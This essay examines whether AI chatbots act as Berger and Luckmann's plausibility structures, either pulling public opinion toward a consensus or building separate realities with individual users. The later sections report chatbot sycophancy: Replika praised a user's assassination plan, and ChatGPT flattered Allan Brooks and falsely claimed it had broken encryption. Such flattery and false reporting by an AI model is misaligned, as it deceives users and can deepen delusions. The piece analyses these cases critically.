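# Can a Chatbot Hold a Society's Shared Reality Together? Berger and Luckmann's Plausibility Structures and the Evidence

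## What Berger and Luckmann meant by a plausibility structure

A plausibility structure is the specific set of people and social processes that keep a picture of the world believable to those who hold it. The term belongs to the sociology of knowledge, which studies how groups come to treat some things as known. Peter Berger coined it, and he and Thomas Luckmann made it central to *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966). They argued that a person continues to take a world for granted only while other people keep confirming it, which they mostly do without noticing.

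Hundreds of millions of people now talk with AI chatbots, which gives the idea of a plausibility structure a new application. If people maintain a shared sense of reality by talking with each other, talking with a chatbot might help maintain it or might weaken it. Whether it could do either depends on what Berger and Luckmann thought a plausibility structure had to do, which is much more than the phrase "socially constructed" suggests.

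Berger and Luckmann deliberately define "reality" plainly, as whatever people recognise as existing whether or not they want it to. "Knowledge" is the certainty that such things are real and have particular features. A Tibetan monk and an American businessman know different things in this sense, and the sociologist's job is to find out how each became certain, what keeps him certain, and how he might lose that certainty.

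### How a human arrangement becomes a fact

Two strangers who live side by side soon develop routines, which they can drop as long as they remember starting them. Their children encounter these routines as the fixed way things are done and absorb them while growing up. Berger and Luckmann argue that every institution, from fatherhood to the law, develops this way. People create it, then encounter it as an external fact, and then internalize it.

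Berger and Luckmann distinguish objective reality, the world as a society's institutions define it, from subjective reality, the same world as one individual apprehends it. The individual's version comes from the institutional one through upbringing. Daily interaction then sustains and modifies it, according to *A new paradigm for the sociology of knowledge* (Eberle, 1992), a review of the book's first twenty-five years. The two versions never match completely, because nobody absorbs a society whole and because things keep happening that put the absorbed version in doubt. People dream, fall ill, watch others die, and meet neighbours who live by other rules. Berger and Luckmann think such neighbours are harder to dismiss than a dream, since a respectable man who dreams of orgies can call it nonsense in the morning but cannot do that with a colony of libertines next door.

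Every society that lasts therefore has ways of keeping the individual's version of reality close to the institutional one. Berger and Luckmann call this reality maintenance and distinguish two kinds. Routine maintenance goes on continuously in everyday life, while crisis maintenance starts when something has visibly shaken people's sense of what is real. Both use much the same social processes, but in a crisis people have to carry them out openly and with more force.

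### The man on the commuter train

The book's best-known example of routine maintenance is a man who commutes to New York from the suburbs. One morning he wakes from a disturbing dream and familiar objects look strange. For a moment he fails to recognise his own face in the bathroom mirror, and later he has the unspeakable suspicion that his wife and children are strangers. Shaving, dressing and eating breakfast in their fixed order more or less restore his everyday world before he leaves the house.

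He knows nobody on the train and speaks to nobody, but Berger and Luckmann write that the other passengers restore his sense of everyday reality. Their behavior shows him a world of serious people going to work, with schedules and responsibilities, a New Haven Railroad and a *New York Times*. The newspaper confirms the outer limits of this world, from the weather report to the job advertisements. By the time the train reaches Grand Central Station, he is awake and sure of himself.

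The other passengers reassure the man without speaking to him or having any view about whether he needs it. If they tried to reassure him, their presence would no longer do so. His newspaper also helps, so the theory has allowed from the beginning for something other than a person to play a part, although he reads it in a carriage full of people who evidently live in the world it describes. Berger and Luckmann invented the scene and measured nothing on any train. The passage relies on readers recognizing the experience, and it offers no data to anyone who doubts that silent strangers do much to sustain a person's sense of reality.

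Strangers supply only the general outline of the man's reality. He depends on his significant others for his sense of who he is. These are the people whose confirmation counts most for his sense of reality and identity, in the book chiefly his wife and children, then friends, neighbours and close business associates. Berger and Luckmann call everyone else a chorus. These less important others, such as maiden aunts, cooks and elevator operators, confirm reality by their number and their ordinary conduct. Significant others tell the man with some feeling that he is important, or that he is a hopeless failure, and the chorus lends its support in small ways. The process is the same for identities he dislikes.

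The two also influence each other. Once even the elevator operator stops saying "sir", the wife may stop believing in her husband's importance. A loyal wife can also help him get that importance accepted at work.

### Why talk does most of the work

Berger and Luckmann consider conversation the most important means of maintaining reality, though very little of the conversation that matters is about reality. In their example, a husband says it is time to leave for the station, and his wife wishes him a good day at the office. Their remarks make sense only in a world where trains run, people are expected at the office, and this is how the couple say goodbye. By exchanging them, the couple confirm all of it. Berger and Luckmann then ask the reader to imagine that the wife instead tells him not to forget his gun. The grammar is just as ordinary, but the exchange is no longer casual, and many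 assumptions about the day ahead no longer hold.

That ease explains why most of the work is implicit. People can be casual about whatever they all take for granted, so casual talk is a sign that they still share those assumptions. An explicit assurance that the office still existed would alarm the man more than comfort him. Everyday reality becomes solid as thousands of casual remarks accumulate, all consistent with one another.

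Conversation also changes the reality it maintains. Something that nobody ever mentions comes to seem less real. People's vague doubts about their religion grow stronger once they discuss them, and Berger and Luckmann say that people talk themselves into their doubts. Talking can do this because it puts experience into shared words, which make a fleeting impression definite and part of the world people have in common. In the widest sense, they count everyone who uses the same language as helping to maintain reality, though they treat face-to-face conversation as the model and all other communication as weaker versions of it.

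Berger and Luckmann's main requirement is therefore that conversation be "continual and consistent" to keep someone's subjective reality in place. A long silence threatens that reality, and so do conversation partners who contradict each other.

### The definition, and seven conditions drawn from the book

Berger and Luckmann argue that subjective reality always depends on a plausibility structure, which they define as "the specific social base and social processes required for its maintenance". For example, a man can go on thinking himself important only among people who treat him as important, and a Catholic can keep the faith only by maintaining a significant relationship with the Catholic community.

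In Berger's usage, a plausibility structure is the social setting around ideas, not the ideas themselves. What seems logical to people depends on assumptions that the setting supports. The sociologist of religion Nancy Ammerman (2018), in *From Canopies to Conversations*, reports that first-time readers often misread "plausibility" as being about logic, as though religious ideas had to be reasonable to survive.

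The seven conditions below are this reference's own list of what a plausibility structure has to do to work, compiled from separate passages of Berger and Luckmann's book so that readers can check a candidate against them. The conditions overlap. Berger and Luckmann give no such list themselves, and they do not say that a structure lacking one of the conditions must fail.

1. Continuity. The confirming contact has to go on. It need not be daily: lovers who meet once a month can make up in intensity for what they lack in frequency, and letters can bridge a separation. But substitutes weaken with time. A Catholic who lives for years among people of another faith can pray, keep up his devotions and go on calling himself a Catholic, and all this will turn hollow unless he sometimes meets other Catholics.

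2. Consistency. The people who confirm a reality have to agree well enough. If a man's wife treats him as a failure and his secretary treats him as a great man, he has a problem, which he can solve by changing his opinion of himself or by changing his company. The book's options include divorce, dismissing the secretary, and giving more weight to his psychoanalyst or his old friends at the club.

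3. Background confirmation. Most support arrives as a by-product of people getting on with their own affairs, like the silent passengers and the goodbye at the door.

4. Weight. Some people count for more than others. If a man's best friend keeps saying that the newspapers are missing large developments beneath the surface, this carries more weight than the same opinion from his barber. Ten casual acquaintances who say it one after another may begin to outweigh a best friend who disagrees. Weight can therefore come from closeness or from sheer number. It can also come from recognised standing, as with a confessor or a psychoanalyst. Berger and Luckmann use the point to explain why the Catholic Church in America tolerated business partnerships across faiths and frowned on marriages across them: an unbelieving colleague is no great danger to belief, and an unbelieving wife is.

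5. A group. A private conviction needs company before it can become a reality. In the book's example a society stigmatises lepers, and a single leper who suspects that he is something better has only a passing fantasy. Once a leper colony is large and durable enough, its members can hold that leprosy is a mark of divine election, and can bring up newcomers to know it.

6. Sanctions on doubt. People in a plausibility structure do not usually refute their doubts. They suspend them, and ridicule is one of the things that help them to do it. A man who feels a doubt coming on also feels ridiculous, because he knows that the others would smile if he voiced it. He smiles at himself, shrugs and carries on. Nobody has to enforce anything, since he has absorbed the sanction and applies it himself. Take away the people who would have smiled and the cure stops working: his own smile grows forced, and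 in the end he frowns and thinks about it.

7. Repair in a crisis. Death, natural disaster and contact with foreigners can all shake a reality, and societies keep procedures ready for them, often rituals. A person who has dealt with a foreigner may have to undergo an elaborate purification. If foreigners start to turn up every week, the crisis procedure becomes a routine, and people spit three times without giving it much thought.

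A single conversation partner might supply some items on the list, such as continuity, but others seem to need several people who know about one another. Ridicule, for example, affects someone who doubts alone only because he can picture particular people hearing him.

### A plausibility structure can sustain a falsehood

The seven conditions leave out truth, as Berger and Luckmann did. They hold that the sociology of knowledge has to deal with whatever passes for knowledge in a society, whether or not it is valid by any standard. They remark that if they were being meticulous, they would put quotation marks around "reality" and "knowledge" every time, and that deciding where the marks can be removed is a job for philosophers. Berger followed the same rule when he studied religion, although he was a Lutheran who also wrote theology. He called this methodological atheism. According to the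 entry on Berger in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, his reason was that social scientists have no tools that could verify religious claims, so they must set aside whether those claims are true.

Berger and Luckmann give a comic example. Suppose somebody wants to convince people that they can communicate with beings from outer space, provided that they live on raw fish. The method is to gather them into a group, keep them apart from outsiders, appoint staff to teach them and deal with lapses, and work out a doctrine that explains why nobody had noticed the connection between raw fish and telepathy before. Berger and Luckmann say that organisers who do this carefully will probably succeed. The example comes from their discussion of alternation, a near-total switch from one taken-for-granted world to another, as in religious conversion. It matters because the method would be the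 same for a sound doctrine.

Something can therefore work as a plausibility structure without being desirable, and its collapse is not in itself a loss. The theory helps explain what would make people agree, but anyone who wants a society to agree on accurate facts also has to ask what would make people right.

On Eberle's reading, Berger and Luckmann held that an individual cannot construct a reality at will, because he works with what he has taken in from others, and institutions keep that reality stable regardless of what the individual wants. This is nearly the reverse of the popular but mistaken reading that facts are whatever anyone makes of them. Both men rejected that reading. Eberle quotes Luckmann as saying that he runs for cover when somebody mentions constructivism, and Berger as saying that he has no affinity with most of the literature that goes by that name.

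Berger and Luckmann thought there were limits to what social support can decide. If two schools of hunters disagree about how to hunt boar, they can see which school kills more. No similar test can settle a dispute between believers in many gods and believers who worship one god without denying the others. The harder a claim is to test in this way, the more its standing depends on who else accepts it. On this view, a plausibility structure matters least where people can easily check things for themselves, and most for beliefs about remote events, history, morals and the general nature of the world.

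### When the base is a whole society

Nearly all the examples so far concern groups, such as a marriage, a colony, a church or a class of commuters, but consensus reality is larger in scale. This report uses the term, which is not Berger and Luckmann's, to mean the facts and assumptions that most members of a society take for granted and expect others to take for granted. Berger and Luckmann come closest to this idea when they remark that most modern societies have a "shared core universe", which people accept without question, alongside various partial universes that coexist through mutual tolerance. They do not explain in that passage what keeps the core in place.

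Berger came closer to explaining the idea a year later in *The Sacred Canopy* (1967), where he applied the theory to religion on his own. He argued that a whole society can serve as a plausibility structure, and his example is Peru before the Spanish conquest. The religious world of the Incas was real to them as long as Inca society stood, because everything people did together confirmed it. When Pizarro killed the ruler Atahualpa, he removed that world's main support, and it began to collapse very quickly. The Incas' gods had seemed obvious within their society, so its destruction undermined belief in them without anyone having to refute it.

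Berger calls it a religious monopoly when one religion has the entire society as its base. Every important social process then confirms that religion, and people do not experience it as one they happen to hold. Medieval France was Catholic by definition. Even so, maintaining a monopoly took constant work. The church controlled education, scholarship and law, rulers defended a frontier that also divided beliefs, and the authorities killed dissenters or kept them apart. Berger adds that, as a rule of thumb, a world with a weaker base needs more explaining. People tend to produce elaborate justifications when something has begun to threaten what they used to accept without any, as medieval Christians and Muslims did when they each wrote learned defences of their own world against the other.

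Under pluralism, several religions and non-religious outlooks compete, and none can compel allegiance. Berger likens this to a market, in which churches have to sell what they used to impose. No group can enlist the whole society, because there are always "all those others" who refuse to confirm its world. The social base for a belief shrinks to a congregation or a single family. The biggest change is in how people hold the belief. Berger describes it moving from something on which all sane people agree to something on which intelligent people differ, and finally becoming what Americans call a religious preference. Someone may believe exactly what his grandmother believed and still be unable to take it for granted as she did, because he knows that it is his own belief and that his neighbor has a different one.

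This part of the theory has a mixed record. Berger expected secularization, the decline of religion in modern life, to advance along with pluralism. Travel outside the West in the late 1960s and 1970s made him doubt that the decline was inevitable, according to the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*. By 2001 he was saying that he had been wrong about secularization and right about pluralism, a remark Detlef Pollack quotes in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Sociology of Religion*. The sociologists Rodney Stark and Roger Finke, whose argument Pollack also summarises, hold that Berger had the effect of competition backwards. They argue that a church with a monopoly loses its appeal, and that rivalry among churches makes people more religious overall. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Stark and Finke's claim is about how religious a population is, and the claim Berger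 kept is about whether people can take their religion for granted. Churches could be full in a country where few believers think that everyone must agree with them.

Ammerman goes further and denies that a belief needs a canopy at all, either one that covers a whole society or the smaller, sealed one of a sect. Berger's picture fit the fundamentalists she studied in the 1980s, who surrounded themselves with like-minded people, but not most of the Americans she later interviewed about religion in their everyday lives. In every tradition, the people who attended services most often also told the most spiritual stories about ordinary life. But attendance mattered less than taking part in the surrounding activities where people chat, such as choir practice, committee meetings and study groups. She concludes that the plausibility structures of modern societies are small, portable and permeable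 sites of conversation, which form when one spiritually inclined person discovers another and they start to talk.

These sites are not closed off from secular life. Ammerman's subjects said that about two-thirds of their friends at work were religiously similar to themselves, and they were more likely to talk about religion in those friendships. Berger had come to describe modern believers as switching between a religious code and a secular one. Ammerman thinks they combine the two in the same sentence, much as Spanglish combines languages, as when someone prays for God to guide the surgeon's hand. She also insists that a plausibility structure includes food, clothing, singing, and the rooms in which people meet, as well as talk.

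Her findings are limited evidence for the theory. People who are already devout presumably seek out choir practice and devout friends, so the association does not show how much the conversation itself contributes. The findings also concern religion, on which modern societies allow people to differ. Ammerman agrees with Berger that a practical, secular way of dealing with the world dominates most public settings, and that people assume others share it when they build an aeroplane or measure a dose of medicine. The small sites she describes depend on this shared outlook but do not create it.

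Berger's and Ammerman's accounts set different conditions for a consensus across a whole society. Berger's requires nearly every important social process to confirm the same world, and he thought modern societies had permanently lost that condition in religion. Ammerman's condition is much easier to meet, but it accounts for a particular outlook only among the people who talk about it. Many scattered conversations would produce a consensus only if they supported the same outlook, and her interviews were not designed to find out whether they did.

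## The view that chatbots restore a common set of facts

Millions of separate conversations could support a single outlook if the same partner took part in all of them. Early in 2026, three writers argued that chatbots are becoming something like that partner and could undo some of what social media did to public opinion. The journalist Dylan Matthews proposed the idea, and the philosopher Dan Williams built on it in an essay of 3 March, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. On 28 March, the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect in the *Financial Times*.

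### Media that pull people together or apart

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews sorts communication technologies by how they affect what a population takes to be real. As a diverging technology spreads, people's senses of reality move apart, usually because they gain access to more perspectives and rival accounts of the facts. A converging technology brings people's senses of reality closer together by giving them more similar perspectives.

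Matthews's classic case of divergence is the printing press in sixteenth-century Europe. It let Lutherans spread their ideas on a scale that earlier heretics, such as the Hussites and the Lollards, never managed. It also let readers compare rival texts, which monks could seldom do when books were copied by hand. He quotes the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein: "Contradictions became more visible". The Catholic Church could eventually print as much as the Lutherans, but it could not stop readers from noticing disagreements.

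Matthews's modern case is social media. He blames the recommendation algorithms, which show each person a version of events that may contradict what the same company shows to that person's family and neighbours. Williams argued in Public Seminar's *Is social media destroying democracy* (2025) that the internet and then social media democratised the public sphere by removing the elite gatekeepers. On his account, populists gained because voters encountered views that elites had kept to the margins. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes a passage that lists "xenophobia, conspiracy theories, and quack science" among these views. A chatbot that gave everybody the same answer would deal with the problem Matthews describes, even if the answer were poor, but it would have to give everybody the experts' answer to deal with the one Williams describes.

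Matthews's example of convergence is American network television news from the 1950s to the 1990s, when NBC, ABC and CBS had almost no other competitors. He cites Charles Ponce de Leon's history of television news, which reports that 90 percent of the television sets in use at the dinner hour in the mid-1960s were showing one of the three network newscasts. By the mid-1970s the share had fallen to 75 percent. A channel gains by being different when it has dozens of competitors but gains little when it has only two, and the three programmes became much alike. They relied heavily on politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for important organisations, so viewers got the impression that everybody who mattered held views within a narrow range. The evening news confirmed the outer limits of the world for a country, roughly as the *New York Times* did for Berger and Luckmann's commuter.

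Matthews acknowledges that this consensus had a drawback. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. A few years later, to Smith's annoyance, a broadcaster could say the same things about civil disobedience without trouble, because the mood of the country and of the newsrooms had changed. For some years, the shared reality that the networks gave Americans left little room for the protesters' case against segregation.

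How far the technology itself produces these effects is disputed. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blog post hostile to the whole thesis, points out that early presses were expensive machines that states soon brought under control, and that cheap print reached ordinary readers in quantity only about a century later. Radio's effect changed within a generation. In the 1930s the American broadcaster Charles Coughlin used it to call for an end to democracy. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in an essay republished by Asia Times, attributes the calmer decades that followed to monopoly, with scarce broadcast spectrum and dominant local newspapers keeping out newcomers like Coughlin.

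These cases suggest that the suppliers of a medium give similar accounts of the world when there are few of them and they have little reason to differ. For now, this supports Matthews's prediction, since very few companies can afford to train a leading chatbot. But the prediction depends on that remaining true, because his own explanation of network news implies that a crowded chatbot market would reward a company for offering a distinctive picture of the world.

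### From the same text to the same answer

Matthews thinks chatbots will rarely disagree about basic facts because their language models learn from enormous and very similar collections of text. His example is from January 2026, after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many of the conservatives in the thread, and Matthews reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* makes a similar case and adds that the leading companies hire from the same few thousand researchers, who bring their training practices with them when they change firms. It also cites a test in which the journalist Kelsey Piper asked two American chatbots from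 different companies and the Chinese model DeepSeek the same 15 questions. She found much the same liberal values in all three, whatever language she used.

Matthews next argues that social media feeds are personal from the start, whereas chatbots "behave basically the same way for everyone" until a user supplies some context. He grants that enthusiasts can customise a model until it behaves very differently, but thinks few people bother. He worries more about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, because in extreme cases it has supported delusions. He suspects that this happens to a minority of users after very long exchanges and that the threat of lawsuits will push companies to reduce it, but he says he does not know. Audits of how chatbots tailor their answers can directly test whether their default behaviour is the same for everyone.

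Answers could be identical and still be bad, so the argument also requires a reason to expect good ones. Part of the reason is again the training text. The Argument notes that Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and the PLOS scientific journals are among the largest sources in a dataset used to train models at Google and Meta, and that newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of it than of the internet. Companies then train the models further to follow mainstream expert opinion and avoid fringe positions. Chatbots' mistakes tend to resemble muddled encyclopedia entries more than conspiracy theories.

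Williams also argues that AI companies have a financial incentive to avoid partisan or false answers. They hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence, and such answers would make the product worse and invite lawsuits. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that the most important customers are businesses, and that lawyers and bankers have no use for a model that gets its facts wrong. This is a reason to expect accuracy on the questions such customers ask. The incentive is weaker when a wrong answer would not lose a client money, as with many disputed questions about politics and history.

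Noah Smith explains the pull towards the middle differently. Democrats mostly talk about politics with other Democrats, so they hear the average view of their own circle. A chatbot is trained on text from both parties, so what they hear from it is closer to the average view of the country. This mechanism is simpler than Williams's, and the two conflict wherever the public and the experts disagree. A model that averaged public opinion would repeat popular errors, while one that followed the experts could pull most people away from the centre of public opinion. From Arse to Elbow makes a related point against Burn-Murdoch, who writes as though expert consensus and moderate views coincided. On climate change, news organisations weakened the expert consensus by giving sceptics a hearing for the sake of balance.

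The last step is to get people to accept what they hear. Williams thinks chatbots have two advantages over human experts here, in passages that Asia Times quotes at length. The first is that they don't tire, so someone who suspects that vaccines cause autism can raise every doubt he has and get an answer to each, while a public health campaign can only repeat its message. The second is that they are polite. Experts who set out to educate the public often come across as condescending, and accepting their corrections means accepting a lower status. Chatbots can correct people "without such status threats", as Williams puts it. If he is right, much of the resistance to expert opinion was a reaction to the experts themselves, and experiments on users can show how much of it disappears when a chatbot gives the correction.

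### Lippmann's bureaus, built for profit

Williams calls the combined effect technocratising because chatbots shift influence back towards expert opinion, after social media had shifted it towards the public. He compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" proposed about a century ago by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued that the modern world had grown too large for anyone to know at first hand. The bureaus would gather facts by scientific methods and explain them to citizens and officials. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, a summary of the essay, reports Williams's view that Western countries partly carried out this idea after the Second World War, as they expanded their civil services and science agencies and journalism became a profession. In his account, social media then broke this arrangement, and profit-seeking companies have now rebuilt it in a form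 Lippmann could not have imagined, with chatbots that answer each citizen's own questions.

Unlike Lippmann's bureaus, which were to collect facts themselves, a chatbot mostly passes on facts that scientists, officials and reporters have collected, so it depends on those institutions surviving. The Argument cites a Pew Research Center study of March 2025 in which people were half as likely to click on a link when Google showed an AI summary above the search results. A later study found that the share of searches ending without a click rose from 54 to 72 percent when a summary appeared. The Argument treats these figures as evidence of centralisation, since people are stopping at one answer where they used to consult several sources. Fewer clicks also mean fewer readers for the publishers whose reporting goes into the answer.

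Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might reduce the diversity of ideas in society. In *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, Banjo (2026) describes asking a well-read friend for good recent business books. He sent her a list from the chatbot Claude that began with Friedman's *The World Is Flat*, published in 2005, which she considers the conventional wisdom of two decades ago. One list proves little, but it illustrates how a model trained on past writing could keep repeating an old consensus after informed people have moved on. Howard K. Smith's case shows why that would matter. The networks' consensus on civil rights changed because people outside it kept arguing, and the public would have been slower to change its mind if it had stopped listening to them.

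The economist Lionel Page (2026), by contrast, argues in *Power to the laypeople!* that AI will reduce experts' power in the market for ideas. He starts from Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 and responded to doubts by invoking his own standing. Page and Williams may both be right, because a layperson with a chatbot can look up what most specialists think and is therefore harder for any single specialist to intimidate.

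Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative", according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*, and says his own extensive use of chatbots persuades him most. A philosopher who asks careful questions may well get better answers than most people do.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

Burn-Murdoch quantified the thesis by comparing the American public's opinions with the answers of four chatbots: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that he took the public's opinions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of voters. The questions covered policy, social issues and conspiracy beliefs, including the claims that elections were rigged and that vaccines cause autism.

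To estimate what the chatbots would do to opinion, he simulated conversations. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who attacked the analysis in UnHerd (2026), describes the procedure. Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users. He told half of them what to believe, on the basis of the survey data, and left the other half without instructions. The simulated users then discussed a range of political subjects with each chatbot. Finally he averaged each user's opening opinion with the chatbot's response, giving the opinion a weight of 80 percent and the response 20 percent:

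new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

All four chatbots moved people away from the extremes, though not towards the same point. Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, which moved most people right but moderated committed conservatives. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled people towards the centre-left by similar amounts, which moved most people slightly left and those on the far left towards the centre. The conspiracy beliefs were more common among people who post on social media than in the general population, and the chatbots almost never endorsed them. Burn-Murdoch concluded that chatbots are converging by nature and push people towards "objective reality".

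Rosen-Birch objects first to the 20 percent figure. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study of persuasion in *Science*, but the researchers had told chatbots to persuade people and then compared the most effective strategies. Their results are weak evidence of how far an ordinary answer moves someone who may not want to change his mind. Rosen-Birch also objects to the simulated users. Nobody has shown that a language model changes its stated opinion for the reasons a person would, and models tend to agree anyway. Finally, he objects that the analysis ignores sycophancy.

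The first objection is stronger than he spells out, because the formula produces convergence whatever position the chatbot holds. Suppose opinions run from −10 on the far left to +10 on the far right, and a chatbot holds a position of −2. A user at −8 moves to −6.8 and a user at +8 moves to +6, so the gap between them shrinks from 16 points to 12.8. It would shrink by the same amount if the chatbot held a position of −10. Any two people who hear the same position end up 20 percent closer together, because the formula is built on the assumption that each of them moves 20 percent of the way toward it.

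If the user on the right instead consults a chatbot at +2, the gap shrinks only to 13.6. Two people who both start at zero but consult different chatbots finish 0.8 points apart. People who choose a chatbot to suit their politics would therefore converge less, and some moderates would drift apart.

From Arse to Elbow also criticises the survey, because Burn-Murdoch's charts place a surprising number of Americans at the left-hand extreme. After an exchange with him on Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the data accentuated differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the movement away from the fringe was actually away from the Democratic mainstream. The blogger also asks why the public still looks polarised after talking to the chatbots. This too follows from the formula, because giving people's starting opinions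 an 80 percent weight mostly preserves the shape of the original distribution.

These criticisms weaken the forecast more than the comparison of answers. As of early 2026, four chatbots from three American companies and one Chinese one gave answers nearer the middle of the survey's scale than its ends, and they rejected well-known false claims that many people accept. The comparison covers only what chatbots say, so it doesn't show what people come to believe. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that durable changes in opinion across a population will remain hard to produce. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise separates a model's power to persuade in conversation from its influence in the world. If they are right, a uniform shift of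 20 percent is much too large.

### What the view needs from a plausibility structure

On this view, chatbots meet three of the seven conditions, namely continuity, consistency and weight. Usage figures offer some support for continuity. Kotran cites OpenAI's figure of more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and a Pew survey in which a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily, though this is still well short of the audience the television networks had at the dinner hour. Consistency comes from chatbots' common training text and defaults. Their weight comes from recognised standing, which depends on people continuing to regard them as a way to learn what experts know.

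Proponents of this view also claim that chatbots offer a kind of repair in a crisis, since a person shaken by a rumour or a disputed video can ask about it at once. But their examples are explicit questions, and they say little about background confirmation, the remarks about other subjects which Berger and Luckmann thought provide most of the support for a reality.

Williams's argument about sanctions against doubt is nearly the opposite of Berger and Luckmann's. They thought that the prospect of ridicule from one's fellows keeps doubts down, while he thinks that chatbots persuade because nobody is there to ridicule the user. Both can be true, because ridicule may hold someone who already belongs to a group and drive away someone who does not. As for the group itself, Matthews, Williams and Burn-Murdoch describe individuals who each consult a chatbot alone, and they assume that people who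 have separately heard the same facts will hold them in common.

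## The view that chatbots give each user a separate reality

People who consult a chatbot alone may also come away believing something that nobody else has heard. The philosopher Lucy Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026) that a user and a chatbot can build up a delusion together. William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study polarization at Northwestern University, predict a milder but far more widespread effect in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (2026). They expect chatbots that earn money from advertising to flatter their users' political views and drive Americans further apart.

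### How a user and a chatbot build a belief together

Complaints about false answers usually concern errors that start with the chatbot, such as an invented court case that a lawyer then cites, but Osler is more interested in those that start with the user. She draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that people do some of their thinking through objects and other people. In the standard example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps a museum's address in a notebook and uses the notebook as other people use their memory.

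Osler replaces Otto's notebook with a chatbot. The notebook held only what he had written in it, but the chatbot might list an invented museum among his favourites and even generate a picture of him inside it. Otto might then remember a visit that never happened. The chatbot also talks, which makes it more like the people he might reminisce with. When a long-married couple recall a holiday, they add details, correct each other, and assure each other that this is how it was. Osler calls a chatbot a "quasi-Other" because people respond to it as a companion even when they know it is not a person.

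People rely on each other to check what is real. When Osler hears an annoying ringing, she asks her partner whether he or she hears it too, in case it is only her tinnitus. A chatbot cannot listen for the ringing. It relies on the user's description and accepts most of it, so it confirms the user's own version of events. Osler gives the example of asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help her recover a fortune that she says her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude treats the vault as real and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer.

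Her main case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, meaning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had told Sarai, his Replika companion chatbot, that he was an assassin of the Sith, an order of villains from *Star Wars*. Sarai replied that it was impressed, called his plan wise, and said it still loved him. Doctors later judged that he was suffering from psychosis.

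Osler points out that people seldom act on their delusions. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler wrote that none of his patients who thought they were generals had ever tried to behave like one. Osler suggests that Sarai's agreement made Chail feel that he shared his mission with somebody, and that this may have helped lead him to act on his beliefs. She presents this as speculation, and it has to remain so, because nobody can know what Chail would have done without the app.

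Berger and Luckmann thought people could talk themselves into religious doubts. If so, people can presumably talk themselves into a grievance or a grandiose idea too. Friends usually limit this by getting bored, changing the subject or smiling at the idea. A chatbot replies at any hour and usually agrees, so the user can keep talking until almost any belief becomes firm. Experiments on sycophancy can measure how far this happens with ordinary users.

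### Why Saul needed the Christians

Holding a belief more firmly is still far from living in a different reality. Berger and Luckmann describe what is needed for an alternation, their term for the near-total switch they saw in religious conversion. The convert needs guides, new significant others on whom he comes to depend emotionally, much as a child depends on his parents. His former companions are dangerous to him because they knew him before and will say "Come off it, Saul", so he also has to separate himself from them, physically if he can. If he cannot, he learns to regard them as people whose opinion no longer counts.

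The convert then has to reinterpret his past. He comes to see everything before the change as either error or preparation, following the pattern "Then I thought... now I know". Berger and Luckmann remark that inventing events is easier than forgetting real ones, so a convert may add episodes that never happened to his life story and sincerely believe them.

Saul of Tarsus had his vision on the road to Damascus and only afterwards sought out the Christians. Berger and Luckmann write that to have a conversion experience "is nothing much" and that the difficulty is to go on taking it seriously. Saul could become the apostle Paul on his own, but he needed a community that recognised him as Paul to keep that identity.

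On this account, a chatbot might guide a user into a new reality and help him explain away his friends' views and reinterpret his past. But the new reality should fade unless other people come to share it or the chatbot can somehow also take the place of a community.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks

The case with the fullest public record began in May 2025, when Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* obtained his entire chat history, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints their investigation. Over 21 days, Brooks spent 300 hours in the conversation, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million.

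Early in the conversation, Brooks remarked that current methods of modelling the world seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who reviewed the transcript, sees this as the point where ChatGPT shifted from accurate answers to flattery. By midnight on the first day, ChatGPT had described Brooks's vague idea about numbers and time as revolutionary. When Brooks objected that he had not even finished high school, ChatGPT listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

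Five days in, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler his friends used to joke he would have once he was rich. He asked for proof of the new mathematics. ChatGPT wrote some real programs, and when they made little progress, it falsely reported success in breaking the encryption that protects global payments. If Brooks could break encryption, a criminal might too, so he wrote to security specialists and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, with messages that ChatGPT had drafted.

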